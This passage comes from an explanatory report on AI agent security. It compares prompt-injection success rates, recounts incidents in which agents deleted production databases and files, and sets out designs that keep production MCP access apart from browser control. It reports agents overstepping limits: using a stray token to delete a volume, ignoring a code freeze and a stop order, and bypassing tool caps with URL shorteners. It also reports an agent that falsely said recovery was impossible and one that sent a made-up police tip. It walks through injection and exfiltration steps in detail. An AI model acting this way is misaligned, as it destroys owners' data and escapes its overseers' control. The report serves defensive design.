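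| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The measured rate is lower than the formula's in every case, and the gap is large after 100 attempts or more, most likely because some targets are harder to attack than others. The 4.7% average probably mixes scenarios where Opus 4.5 was easy to fool with others where attacks almost never worked. Repeated attempts soon succeed in the easy scenarios and keep failing in the hard ones, so the overall success rate levels off. For the same reason, the 55% figure for 1,000 attacks is probably too high if they all have the same target.

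This is less reassuring than it looks, because repeated attempts often succeed. Attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases after 100 attempts, and against Opus 4.6 in 57.1% of cases after 200 attempts with its safeguards on. A company also doesn't know whether its own agent is one of the easy targets.

Attack texts also differ in how often they work, so an attacker gains more from trying many texts than from repeating one. If eight of 10,000 possible texts always work on a given agent and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.08%. An attacker who picks one text and sends it 1,000 times will almost certainly fail, while an attacker who sends 1,000 different texts has a better than even chance of finding one that works and can then reuse it. Real models are less predictable than this example, because the same text can fail once and succeed later.

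Whether attacks succeed independently of one another also affects who is harmed. In 1,000 attacks with an average success rate of 0.08%, the expected number of successes is 0.8, whether or not the attacks are independent. Independent successes would be scattered, but if one text works reliably against a popular model, many companies that use that model and the same MCP server could lose data in the same week, including companies with a good record over the past year.

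### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test uses attacks written beforehand. A real attacker can see that an attempt failed, change the wording and try again, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. The researcher who got Claude to upload private chat text in October 2025 changed the wording and tried again when Claude began to refuse.

Attacks in a fixed test also succeed less often over time, because companies can train models to resist well-known attacks and adjust classifiers to catch them. Defenses don't improve as much against newly invented attacks. Anthropic warns that Claude in Chrome may face new attacks that its evaluations didn't cover.

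Some tests use an attacker that adapts. In a browser test in November 2025, Anthropic gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks that Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The old safeguards reduced that to 7.6%, and improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. Almost all of the reduction came from the improved safeguards, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model shouldn't expect attacks to succeed only 1.4% of the time.

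The 1.4% is also far below the 63% that Gray Swan measured for the same model after 100 attempts. The two tests used different attacks and safeguards, and they counted successes differently. Anthropic divided the successful attacks by all the attacks the model encountered, while Gray Swan's figure is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. An agent that resists 99 attacks and obeys the last has a 1% failure rate by Anthropic's method but counts as compromised by Gray Swan's. For a database of customers' addresses, Gray Swan's measure is closer to what the owner needs to know, since one successful attack may be enough to take everything the agent can read.

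An attacker can build an agent similar to the shop's, because the leading models and many of the MCP servers that companies connect to them are on sale to anyone. The attacker can then try out as many texts on it as the budget allows, and may send the shop only the one that worked in testing. Practising on the shop itself would be harder. Someone who emails the shop can't see the agent's context and learns only whether any data came back, so it's hard to tell why an attempt failed, and a few hundred strange emails might attract attention.

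## How do agents damage production systems when nobody attacks them?

An agent can delete a live database while trying to do its assigned task. In the incidents that owners described publicly in 2025 and 2026, the agent often mistook a live system for a test copy, or responded to an error by removing whatever seemed to cause it. It also had enough access to carry out the mistaken action. Google Cloud lists "naive error handling" alongside prompt injection among the risks of agents that act without waiting for approval.

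Most of these accounts come from the people who lost the data, often in posts on Reddit or X. They help explain how such damage happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

### Taking a live system for a copy

Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame", 2026) retells a Reddit post by a developer who connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a website's live Supabase database in July 2026 while reworking the site. The agent could run commands and fix problems with the database's structure. It ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma, a program that manages database structure, does part of this work in a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that it wipes and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the address of the live database instead of a shadow database.

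Prisma wiped the live database and began to rebuild it from outdated files. The reset affected all 22 tables, including users and reviews, and two tables disappeared altogether because the old files didn't include them. Within minutes the agent stopped, told the developer that the database was gone and said it was at fault. Most of the content was recoverable from backups and other sources, but the developer still had to rebuild the site.

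That command's name gives no sign that it can erase anything, so a filter that looked for words such as "drop" or "delete" would have let it through.

Another developer lost 48,218 files to a similar confusion in September. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, the developer had asked Claude Code to copy some files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair jobs went well. For the last, the agent had to clear out an old test folder containing 614 Windows "junctions", which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. These pointed to the live files. The agent's clean-up followed them and, in just over 100 seconds, deleted what it found. It also destroyed the stored history that Git would have used to restore the files.

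Testing an agent doesn't always reveal the damage it can do in production. In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried the assistant OpenClaw on a test mailbox, where it worked correctly. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* reports that on her real Gmail account it began deleting and archiving hundreds of emails, and continued after she told it to stop.

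In September 2026, after investigating security incidents that involved Claude, Anthropic described a related fault that it called "biased reasoning". The model had tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was working on the real internet. Training may be partly responsible, since models do much of their practice in simulated environments.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments, and it kept its data with a hosting company called Railway. In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when a credential didn't match. PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the first two days of what followed:

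- **Friday 24 April.** The agent tried to clear the error by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. It searched for a key that would let it do this and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. One call deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.
- **Saturday 25 April.** Rental firms had customers arriving and no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data.
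- **Sunday 26 April.** Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that this took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive found out.
- **Tuesday 28 April.** Railway published its own account. It had by then changed its API so that customers can undo a deletion for 48 hours.

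Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete anything else. He writes that Railway's tokens had no scopes. Railway disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab says customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He concedes that Railway didn't make the choice obvious. Crane also believed that Railway kept backups only on the deleted volume, but Abdelwahab says Railway keeps others offsite and that the deletion made the backups look unavailable.

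Much of what Crane says about the agent's reasons comes from a "confession" it wrote when he asked for an explanation. It said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*, rightly warns that such a self-diagnosis isn't wholly reliable. A model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it is true. The evidence for the deletion call and the misplaced token is stronger, because Railway confirms both.

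Abdelwahab recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. A fixed set of tools doesn't restrict an agent that also has a shell and finds a token on disk, as the PocketOS agent did, so his claim that the server makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

### The Replit agent and the code freeze

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a database belonging to SaaStr, a business for software founders. SaaStr's owner had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody changes the software, and had told the agent not to touch anything. According to Vanlightly's *Remediation*, the agent then said that a rollback was impossible and the data was gone forever. The owner tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

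An agent that has just made a serious mistake about a system may well be wrong about how to repair it too. Vanlightly describes another case from the same month, in which Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted a user's files and failed to recover them. After an incident like this, the owner should stop the agent and check with the hosting company before accepting that anything is lost.

### What Claude did on real websites

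Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that Claude took on other organisations' websites, during tests and in Anthropic staff's work. The cases fall into four groups: Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to get around limits in a web tool. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

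Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool when the tool returned an error. A scientist would probably have emailed the university at that point. The model instead found a script on the server that would return any file, including the script's own code, and used a flaw in that code to run its calculations on the university's machine.

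In another test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get data that a local government charges for. It took working access tokens from a settings file that the government's property map sends to every visitor's browser, and used them to query the map's server directly. As at PocketOS, the agent used an accessible credential that was meant for another purpose.

Some of the form submissions began with a missing page or a misunderstanding. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model closed it by accident, and it submitted the real form instead. Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission, but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Anthropic's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa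 applications to the US State Department. Repeated attempts could cost a shop money. If a refund tool pays the customer but times out before confirming the payment, an agent that tries again may pay twice.

Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. It was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including one about an unsolved homicide. On 18 July, it entered an invented sighting in the tip form and submitted it. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, and according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, it notified the police on 8 October. The department called the two-month delay unacceptable. Anthropic makes the model and still took more than two months to notice, so an ordinary customer can't count on spotting such an action quickly.

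Anthropic runs each test task hundreds to thousands of times, partly to catch rare behaviour, according to ITmedia. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises an earlier Anthropic document on Mythos Preview. Anthropic's monitoring found that the model circumvented a restriction in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). One task can take dozens of completions. At a rate of 0.01%, a company whose agents produced 100,000 completions a day could see up to ten workarounds a day, though most would probably be harmless.

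The same document reports tests of destructive behaviour in coding. Mythos Preview behaved destructively in 18 to 25% of cases, compared with 40 to 48% for Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. The models were continuing output whose start had been supplied to them, so the percentages don't apply to normal use. The comparison still suggests that newer models behave destructively less often.

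Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards work. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic also dropped some public tests or moved them offline, and added automatic detection and blocking to its web tools. When Anthropic tried the new detection on the reported cases, it blocked all of them. The result is encouraging, but the test wasn't hard, because Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like.

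Anthropic is also removing or fixing training environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, so some of Claude's training may have taught it the habit the report describes. Customers can't correct that and have to wait for a model trained differently.

### Written instructions and enforced limits

In four of these five cases, the model had a written instruction that should have prevented the damage. The last column gives the limit that would probably have helped most.

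| Case | Written instruction | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| SaaStr's database | Touch nothing during the code freeze | A read-only database login until the freeze ended |
| PocketOS's database | Don't guess, and run no destructive Git commands unless the user asks | A delay before Railway's API deletes a volume for good |
| The website on Supabase | None reported | A separate test database |
| The 48,218 files | Leave the originals alone | An account that could read the live folder but not change it |
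| Haiku 4.5's form | Stop before the final submission | An offline copy of the website |

The Replit agent seems to have simply disobeyed. The agent that deleted the 48,218 files may have been trying to comply, but it didn't know that the junctions led to the originals, and rewording the instruction wouldn't have changed that. PocketOS's rule, as the agent quoted it, covered destructive Git commands but not deleting a volume through an API. The instructions behind the police tip had a gap too, because they ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms.

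Incidents show only the times an instruction failed. Instructions may well prevent many other mistakes, and they take almost no effort to write. But Crane is right that they are "advisory, not enforcing". A read-only login blocks deletions even if the model forgets the rule, misreads the folder or meets a case nobody anticipated.

A narrower token might not have been enough to protect PocketOS. Abdelwahab describes project tokens that are limited to a single environment, but he doesn't mention limiting them to one kind of operation, so a token for changing production domains might still have been able to delete a production volume. The delay is safer because it works whatever the token allows.

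Enforced limits can also fail if they restrict the wrong thing. Anthropic had capped the length of the web addresses that some of its tools would fetch, partly to block injection attacks. Several Claude models got past the cap with free URL shorteners, which replace a long address with a short one. The tools enforced the cap correctly, but it applied only to the address the model entered, not to the page it reached.

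Some limits also depend on judging what the agent is doing. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. If it flags one, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier can catch behaviour that no specific rule forbids, but it can also miss some, so it is a weaker guarantee than a login without permission to delete.

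### Would a person have made the same mistake?

People delete production databases too, and anyone with the same access could have caused the losses described here. Many Reddit users who discussed the 48,218 files blamed the developer for not keeping a copy elsewhere. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, is similarly unsympathetic to PocketOS. It argues that Cursor's dangers were well known, and that stronger protections won't help if teams like PocketOS turn them off.

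It can even be hard to tell whether an agent or a person made the mistake. In October 2026, the Swedish version of the television show *The Challenge* lost its edited season weeks before the premiere. *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* (Tom's Hardware) cites a newspaper whose sources blamed an AI agent with access to the production server. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor", and *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 denied AI was responsible. The case shouldn't count as agent damage on this evidence. Either way, the backup had failed, and the editors had to start again from the raw footage.

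Access and backups matter more than whether a person or an agent makes the mistake, but agents still raise the risk, partly because they are fast. A person usually takes longer than an agent to get from an error message to a deletion, though a script deletes files equally quickly whoever starts it. The PocketOS agent met an error, looked for a token and used the one it found, without pausing long enough for anyone to object.

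Agents also do far more work than employees. Suppose that an employee and an agent each make a destructive mistake once in 10,000 tasks. An employee who does 20 tasks a day would make one every 500 working days on average, or about every two years. A company whose agents do 5,000 tasks a day would have one every two days. The agents would need to be 250 times as reliable to cause no more accidents than the employee.

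The third difference is hesitation. Abdelwahab writes that people know "production" and "staging" mean different things even when an API treats them alike, and that people who realise they have made a mistake stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going. That fits OpenClaw, but the agents that wiped the Supabase database and the 48,218 files did stop and tell their users, though only after the damage was done. A person who found an unfamiliar token in an unrelated file might have wondered whether to use it.

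Many existing protections rely on that hesitation, and software companies often put them only in interfaces meant for people. In April 2026, Railway's dashboard already delayed volume deletions by 48 hours, but the older part of its API that the agent called did not. Crane had the same access as his agent, but if he had deleted the volume from the dashboard, he could have reversed the deletion himself.

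## Why keep production MCP access apart from computer use?

An agent with production MCP tools and control of a browser can read customers' records with the tools and send them out through the browser. One hostile web page may be enough to make it do so. Running the two in separate sessions, each with its own context, closes this route. The separation works best if the sessions exchange only a few checked values.

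### Where the advice comes from

OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to give this advice outright in their guides. It is an inference from their rules for similar cases, so nobody should present it as an official requirement.

The closest rule to this separation is in OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide to older models that write long reports from public and private sources. For sensitive data, OpenAI recommends doing the public web research first, then making a second call with access to the private MCP server but not the web. OpenAI gives the same advice in another guide for comparing a company's public announcement with CRM records. Both guides are about web search, where the agent only sends queries and opens pages. With computer use, it can also fill in forms, upload files and press buttons in any logged-in account, so the case for separation is stronger.

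Anthropic's guidance on computer use comes close to recommending this separation. It suggests that API developers keep sensitive data, such as login details, away from a model that controls a screen. A developer who followed this strictly couldn't connect a customer database to the same session. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* strongly advises desktop users against screen control in apps that contain other people's personal information, which would rule out most order systems.

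According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a prompt injection can succeed only if Claude can both read something from outside the sources the user trusts and take an action that could harm the user. Removing either ability makes an attack harder. Google Cloud recommends a policy that denies agents read-write tool access to production resources, whether or not they have a browser. This would remove much of their ability to take harmful actions.

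### The argument in five premises

1. A screen shows text that outsiders can write.
2. A browser or desktop can send data almost anywhere.
3. Production MCP tools supply private data and the power to change it.
4. Everything the agent reads in one session shares a context.
5. Clicks aren't subject to the limits on MCP tools.

If all five hold, a stranger's web page can influence an agent that has customers' data and several ways to send it out.

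Outsiders write much of what appears on a screen, even in a company's own software. A screenshot of the shop's order page, for example, includes the note a customer typed under the address. OpenAI tells developers to treat websites, PDFs, emails, calendar invites, chats and tool outputs as untrusted. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) adds that manipulated images and deceptive buttons can mislead an agent. According to Anthropic, Claude Code hides other apps while Claude controls the screen and leaves the terminal out of screenshots. That keeps an unrelated chat window out of the context but doesn't filter the page Claude is working on.

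On the second premise, OpenAI's rule that typing counts as sending makes sense because a web page's code can read each character as it is typed, which is how search boxes suggest results before anyone presses Enter. OpenAI also counts visiting a URL that contains sensitive data as sending that data. It warns that the user may never notice such a visit because it can happen in the background.

The third premise is weaker if the tools are narrow, since one that returns only a parcel's location supplies very little worth stealing.

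The shared context lets data pass from one tool to another. Embrace The Red's *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data* examines this problem in ChatGPT. In the earlier CRM example, the agent read the hostile page before it looked up the customer. OpenAI also describes the reverse order, in which the agent already has a sales lead's record when it reads a web page with instructions to include that record in its next search. In that case, blocking the CRM once the agent opens a web page would be too late.

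Clearing old material from the context doesn't reliably restore the separation. For long sessions, Anthropic recommends dropping old screenshots and replacing the conversation with a summary that keeps all the user's instructions word for word. If the model has mistaken a line on a web page for one of those instructions, the summary could keep that line too.

The fifth premise most distinguishes computer use from web search. Suppose the shop's MCP server only lets the agent look up an order, and the shop has given it a read-only token. If the agent also controls a browser where Nadia is logged in to the order system, the same order appears there with a refund button, and the MCP server's limits don't stop the agent from clicking it.

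Other controls have similar gaps. Anthropic says the settings that limit network access in Cowork don't apply to MCP servers or to Claude in Chrome. Docker's *MCP* warns that connecting an MCP server to one of its sandboxes doesn't restrict or inspect the sandbox's other traffic. Claude asks before it uses each desktop app, but Anthropic says a link clicked in a permitted email app may open in Chrome even if the user never allowed Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window but can't stop the link from opening. If an attacker's link contains private data, opening it is enough to leak that data.

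A developer can make the fifth premise false for a page they know in advance. In an OpenAI sample, a model fills in a visitor badge form through a driver, the code that carries out its actions. The driver can only read the page, type and click, and a check accepts only the name Mira and one button, so the model's access is as narrow as it would be through a good MCP tool. But nobody can write such a check for pages they haven't seen, and people often give agents a browser to read unfamiliar pages.

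Keeping production access apart from computer use removes the browser as a source of attacks and as a way to send data out, but it doesn't make the production session safe. An agent with no browser can still read hostile text in the database itself, as happened with the agent that leaked Supabase credentials through a support ticket.

### The vendors' rules for computer use

OpenAI sorts risky actions by how much the user has to be involved:

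| The user must | Examples |
|---|---|
| Take over | The last step of a password change; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Confirm just before the action | Deleting data; changing permissions or API keys; sending a message; confirming a payment; running newly downloaded software |
| Approve in the original request | Logging in to a site the user asked for; uploading or moving files; sending specific sensitive data to a specific place |

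If the approval in the last row is missing or unclear, the agent should finish the safe part of the job and ask for confirmation right before the risky step, since OpenAI advises against asking earlier than necessary. The agent should state which data it will share, with whom and why.

Instructions on a screen never count as permission, however urgent they look. Neither does the model's own request, so the developer's software has to enforce these rules. Telling the model about them helps but doesn't replace enforcement.

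Enforcement is harder when the agent submits several actions together. The model may return a batch of clicks that can complete a multistep operation, so Anthropic advises checking each action before it runs. If the model writes a script instead, a person who approves the script approves everything in it, so OpenAI wants developers to build the permission checks into the functions that the script can call.

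The vendors also agree that computer use should be restricted and supervised. Anthropic recommends a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges, a list of permitted domains, and a person to confirm consequential decisions. OpenAI also recommends using a fresh browser profile, limiting steps, time or cost, and checking the actual result, since the model's final answer may be wrong. It tells developers to keep credentials out of page text and screenshots.

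A fresh profile is probably the easiest of these measures to set up. It contains no saved logins, so the agent can't reach the refund button through Nadia's account.

### Objections

Models now resist most injected instructions, which is the best reason to think that separating production MCP access from computer use will matter less in future. No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. That may be good enough for an agent that handles nothing confidential.

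But the companies that build these defences don't treat them as sufficient. OpenAI says no automated filter can catch every case, and Anthropic calls its classifiers one layer of defence. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifiers ran automatically for developers who used its official computer use tool, but not for those who had defined their own screenshot and click tools. A company could easily read test results for the official tool and then deploy its own. Separation doesn't depend on the company's choice of model or classifier, because a successful injection can't retrieve orders if the browser session has no access to them.

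**Human approval can miss data theft.** Anthropic calls human confirmation of irreversible actions the most effective defence against prompt injection, regardless of what classifiers do. It works well for a payment, where the amount and recipient are on the screen. A theft is harder to spot because it can consist of ordinary steps, such as an order search followed by some typing. Some products also don't ask for approval. OpenAI requires developers to turn off MCP approvals for its deep research models, on the grounds that the tools can only read. The CRM theft needed only read-only tools, which may be why OpenAI's guide also recommends splitting the work.

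**Some tasks need both.** Suppose a shop uses a small carrier that accepts claims for lost parcels only through a web form. The agent needs details from the shop's database to fill in the form, but it doesn't need database access in the browser session. The shop's software can look up the order and give that session just the parcel's tracking number, weight and declared value. A hostile page could then steal those three facts about one parcel, most of which the carrier was going to receive anyway.

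Production access and browser use are harder to keep apart when a job goes back and forth between them. For example, an agent might have to compare 300 claims on the carrier's site with 300 orders. Ordinary code can run the loop and start a short browser session for each claim, but this takes longer to build and costs more to run than letting one agent do everything. For a job the company does only once, having an employee do it may be cheaper than either option.

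**Anthropic, one of the leading vendors, offers the two together**, so it evidently thinks the combination is acceptable for some purposes. Anthropic says that Claude in Cowork first looks for a connector to a service such as Gmail or Slack, then tries a browser, and controls the screen only if neither works. It also says that computer use in Claude Code is a built-in MCP server that developers enable from the same menu as any other.

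Those purposes are mostly personal. Anthropic offers screen control in Cowork on individual plans but not on Team and Enterprise plans, and it doesn't currently offer its computer use tool in Managed Agents, its hosted service for developers. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic doesn't give safety as the reason and the Cowork feature is still in beta. The warning about apps with other people's data is better evidence, because it covers the kind of system a company would connect.

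Adding a shell to computer use gives an attacker little more to use if both control the same machine and that machine contains nothing valuable. Anthropic's API example, in which Claude saves a picture of a cat to the desktop, seems to go against the advice even more directly because it pairs the two, but Anthropic's reference implementation runs both inside one container.

If the agent runs in a disposable sandbox with no production credentials, a hostile page can't reach the order database, because premise three no longer holds and no logged-in account provides the wider route in premise five. The page can still spoil the job, report false information or make the agent send unwanted requests to other websites. OpenAI gives each Agents API session a separate workspace, which makes such a sandbox fairly easy to set up.

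The sandbox does not help if the developer also connects the production MCP server to the session, because the server's results enter the same context as the screenshots. Anthropic says that isolation in Cowork also limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude can read or do.

### One hostile page in three designs

Suppose an attacker posing as a customer emails the shop about a late parcel and links to a fake tracking page for a small carrier. The carrier has no MCP server, so the agent has to open the page in a browser. The page shows a plausible status, "held at depot". Below it, the attacker has added instructions in small print for AI agents to look up the shop's last 50 orders and enter the addresses in the feedback box to release the parcel.

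**One session with both tools.** If the model follows the small print, the theft takes four steps:

1. The browser opens the page, and a screenshot of it enters the context.
2. The model calls the order search tool. The employee's token permits this, so the server returns 50 orders.
3. The model types the addresses into the feedback box.
4. The page's code sends them to the attacker, whether or not the model presses "submit".

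No software failed here. The MCP server answered a permitted query, and the browser typed where the model told it to.

**Two sessions joined by free text.** The browser session now has no order tools. It visits the page and writes a short free-text report. A second session, which has no browser, reads the report, then looks up the order and drafts a reply.

The attacker can't use the feedback box any more, because the session that can reach it has no addresses. But that session's report can still pass the attacker's instruction to the second model. It might say that the parcel is held at the depot and that the carrier needs the last 50 delivery addresses to release it. The second model hasn't seen the suspicious page, only a plain sentence from a model it works with, so it may put the addresses in the draft. If the employee sends the draft without reading it closely, the attacker gets the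 addresses.

PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* demonstrated this problem soon after OpenAI released Agent Builder, a tool for linking agents into workflows. The first of three agents read submissions to a Google Form, the second fetched new contacts from Salesforce, a CRM, and the third sent emails to potential customers. PromptArmor submitted a form posing as a partner under a confidentiality agreement, and the third agent emailed the Salesforce records to PromptArmor.

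In its reasoning, the first agent had called the text an attempt at social engineering and decided not to act on it. It also decided it could pass the text to the next agent as long as it didn't follow the instructions itself. PromptArmor then added a guardrail before the third agent, where another model checked the incoming text for injections but let it through.

This is one demonstration by a company that sells protection against such attacks, and it used models that are now old. It also left out human approval, which OpenAI recommends. Even so, it shows that dividing a job among several agents doesn't by itself prevent these attacks. The third agent received both the attacker's text and the customer data and could send email, so in practice it was as exposed as a single agent with every tool.

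The shop's two-session design is safer than PromptArmor's workflow because the second session can only save a draft. The design is still vulnerable to any attack that can be expressed in a sentence.

**Two sessions joined by validated fields.** Here the browser session must return a tracking number, a status and a date. Ordinary code checks them before the second session starts. The tracking number must match the one in the shop's records, the status must be one of five words (such as "delivered" or "delayed"), and the date must fall within the last 60 days. The code discards everything else.

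If the browser session now follows the instructions in the small print, it can't read any orders, and its output has no field for the request for addresses. It can return only one of five statuses and one of 60 dates, which allows 300 possible messages, or a little over eight bits of information. The attacker can choose which of the 300 it returns, but none of them contains an instruction.

The attacker can still give a false status, because validation checks only a value's form. A false "returned" might lead the shop to refund a parcel that arrived, so a refund shouldn't depend on a status from a page that the customer supplied.

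OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* recommends this method, with fixed lists of values and required field names between steps, and says it greatly reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Some of the remaining risk comes from fields that accept too wide a range of text. If the shop adds a fourth field for the depot's name and accepts any text, the attacker can put a whole sentence in it. Limiting the field to a list of known depots or a short code would prevent that.

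For simple handoffs, a model may not need to write any text. In OpenAI's Decisions feature, the application lists every permitted action beforehand and the model picks one. In OpenAI's example, the model chooses whether to send a message to billing, technical support or a person for review.

### Keeping the two sessions apart

OpenAI's CRM advice, which is easy to apply, is to split the work into two requests. The first has only web search and collects facts from a company's announcement. The second receives those facts from the developer and has only the CRM search tool. As OpenAI says, this keeps customer records out of web queries and URLs, even if the facts pass between the requests as free text. A hostile page might still distort the comparison between the facts and the CRM records, so it is worth passing figures and dates in validated fields.

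Separate requests can still share context. In OpenAI's API, the `previous_response_id` setting continues an earlier conversation. If a developer uses it to link the CRM request to the web request, the CRM request's context will include the web pages. It's safer to start a new conversation for the CRM request and copy over only the checked values.

Sessions can also share a browser profile, a folder of files or memory. Anthropic says, for example, that Cowork in the cloud uses the same memory as Claude's ordinary chats. If a hostile page planted a false note in that memory, a later session might read it. OpenAI recommends separate environments for workloads that must not share data, and the same reasoning applies to anything else that persists between sessions.

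The public part should come first where possible, so that the web session runs before anyone has looked up private data. That order doesn't work if, for example, a sales agent needs the CRM to find out which companies to research. In that case, ordinary code can take the company names from the CRM and give the web session one name at a time. The names still reveal whom the firm hopes to sell to, but the contacts and notes stay in the CRM.

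For developers who query the sensitive server first and then continue in the same workflow, OpenAI suggests having a second model check each outgoing tool call and return "block" or "allow". PromptArmor's guardrail was a similar check, and it failed. Where calls should follow a fixed pattern, code can enforce a stricter check. For example, if every search should consist of a company name and the word "revenue", code can reject any query that contains an email address or runs to 400 characters.

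### CaMeL and its cost in completed tasks

CaMeL, the design that Supabase suggests to companies that run their whole system, applies this separation inside a single task. Researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. For the late parcel, it would work roughly like this:

1. One model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that opens the tracking page, extracts the status, looks up the order and saves a draft.
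2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the page and returns the status.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It records where each value came from and who may see it, and checks this against the company's rules before every tool call.

The first model never reads the page, so the small print can't add a step to the program and can only affect the value of the status, as in the design with validated fields. The interpreter's records add a second protection. If a program tried to send a customer's address to a carrier, the call could be blocked by a rule that allows the address to go only to the customer and the shop's staff. Somebody has to write those rules, and a shop with a dozen tools would need quite a few.

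On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. These results come from 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Some tasks will probably always suit CaMeL poorly, such as "do whatever this email asks", because the employee wants outside text to decide the next step.

Screen control is much harder to protect in this way. An agent usually has to look at the screen before it knows where to click, so the planning model would have to read the untrusted page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper from January 2026, the planning model writes the entire plan before it sees the screen, with branches for what might appear. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also push the agent into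 the wrong branch by altering the screen, for example with a fake error message that triggers the steps for a failed login.

On these figures, an agent with the strict design completes about 8% fewer tasks when it works through tools, and at least 43% fewer when it works through a screen. A company that keeps the two apart can use the strict design for the session with the order database, where a mistake could do serious damage, and an ordinary agent for the browser session, where little is at stake.

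## How is a production connection limited to what the task needs?

A developer can limit which data a production connection reaches, which account it uses, which tools it offers and how much it can read or spend. As in the deletion cases above, these limits are most reliable when software outside the agent, such as a database, login system or payment program, enforces them.

The example is the shop's support agent, which uses the live database to answer questions about orders and may now also propose refunds. The shop has 200,000 customers.

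### The careless setup

The quickest way to connect this agent takes a few minutes. The developer installs a general database server whose `run_sql` tool runs any query the model writes, and gives the server the administrator's password. The developer then connects the payment company's MCP server with a key that never expires and leaves every tool on both servers available.

The agent will probably work well, since it can write any query and so answer almost any question about an order. It can also read every customer's address, change prices, delete the order table and refund any payment, and a stranger's email could lead it to do any of these.

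Some vendors' defaults are similarly broad. Unless the developer restricts it, Supabase's server can reach every project in the user's organisation, and an agent that only needs to read orders also gets tools to create and pause projects. MongoDB's server lets an agent change the database unless the developer turns on read-only mode.

### Limiting the data

The developer can build the agent using a test copy of the production data. Once the agent answers real customers, it needs current records, such as those for this morning's parcels, which the test copy doesn't contain.

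The shop can provide current records through a read replica, a read-only second database that continuously copies the live one. A badly written query on the replica is less likely to slow down the shop's checkout page. Using the replica protects the live database from damage, but the replica holds all the same data, which can still be stolen.

A view reduces what there is to steal. It is a saved query that a database account can read as if it were a table. This one uses the syntax of AlloyDB, Google's Postgres-compatible database:

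```sql
CREATE VIEW agent_orders WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT order_id, ordered_on, status, tracking_number, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $@customer_id;
```

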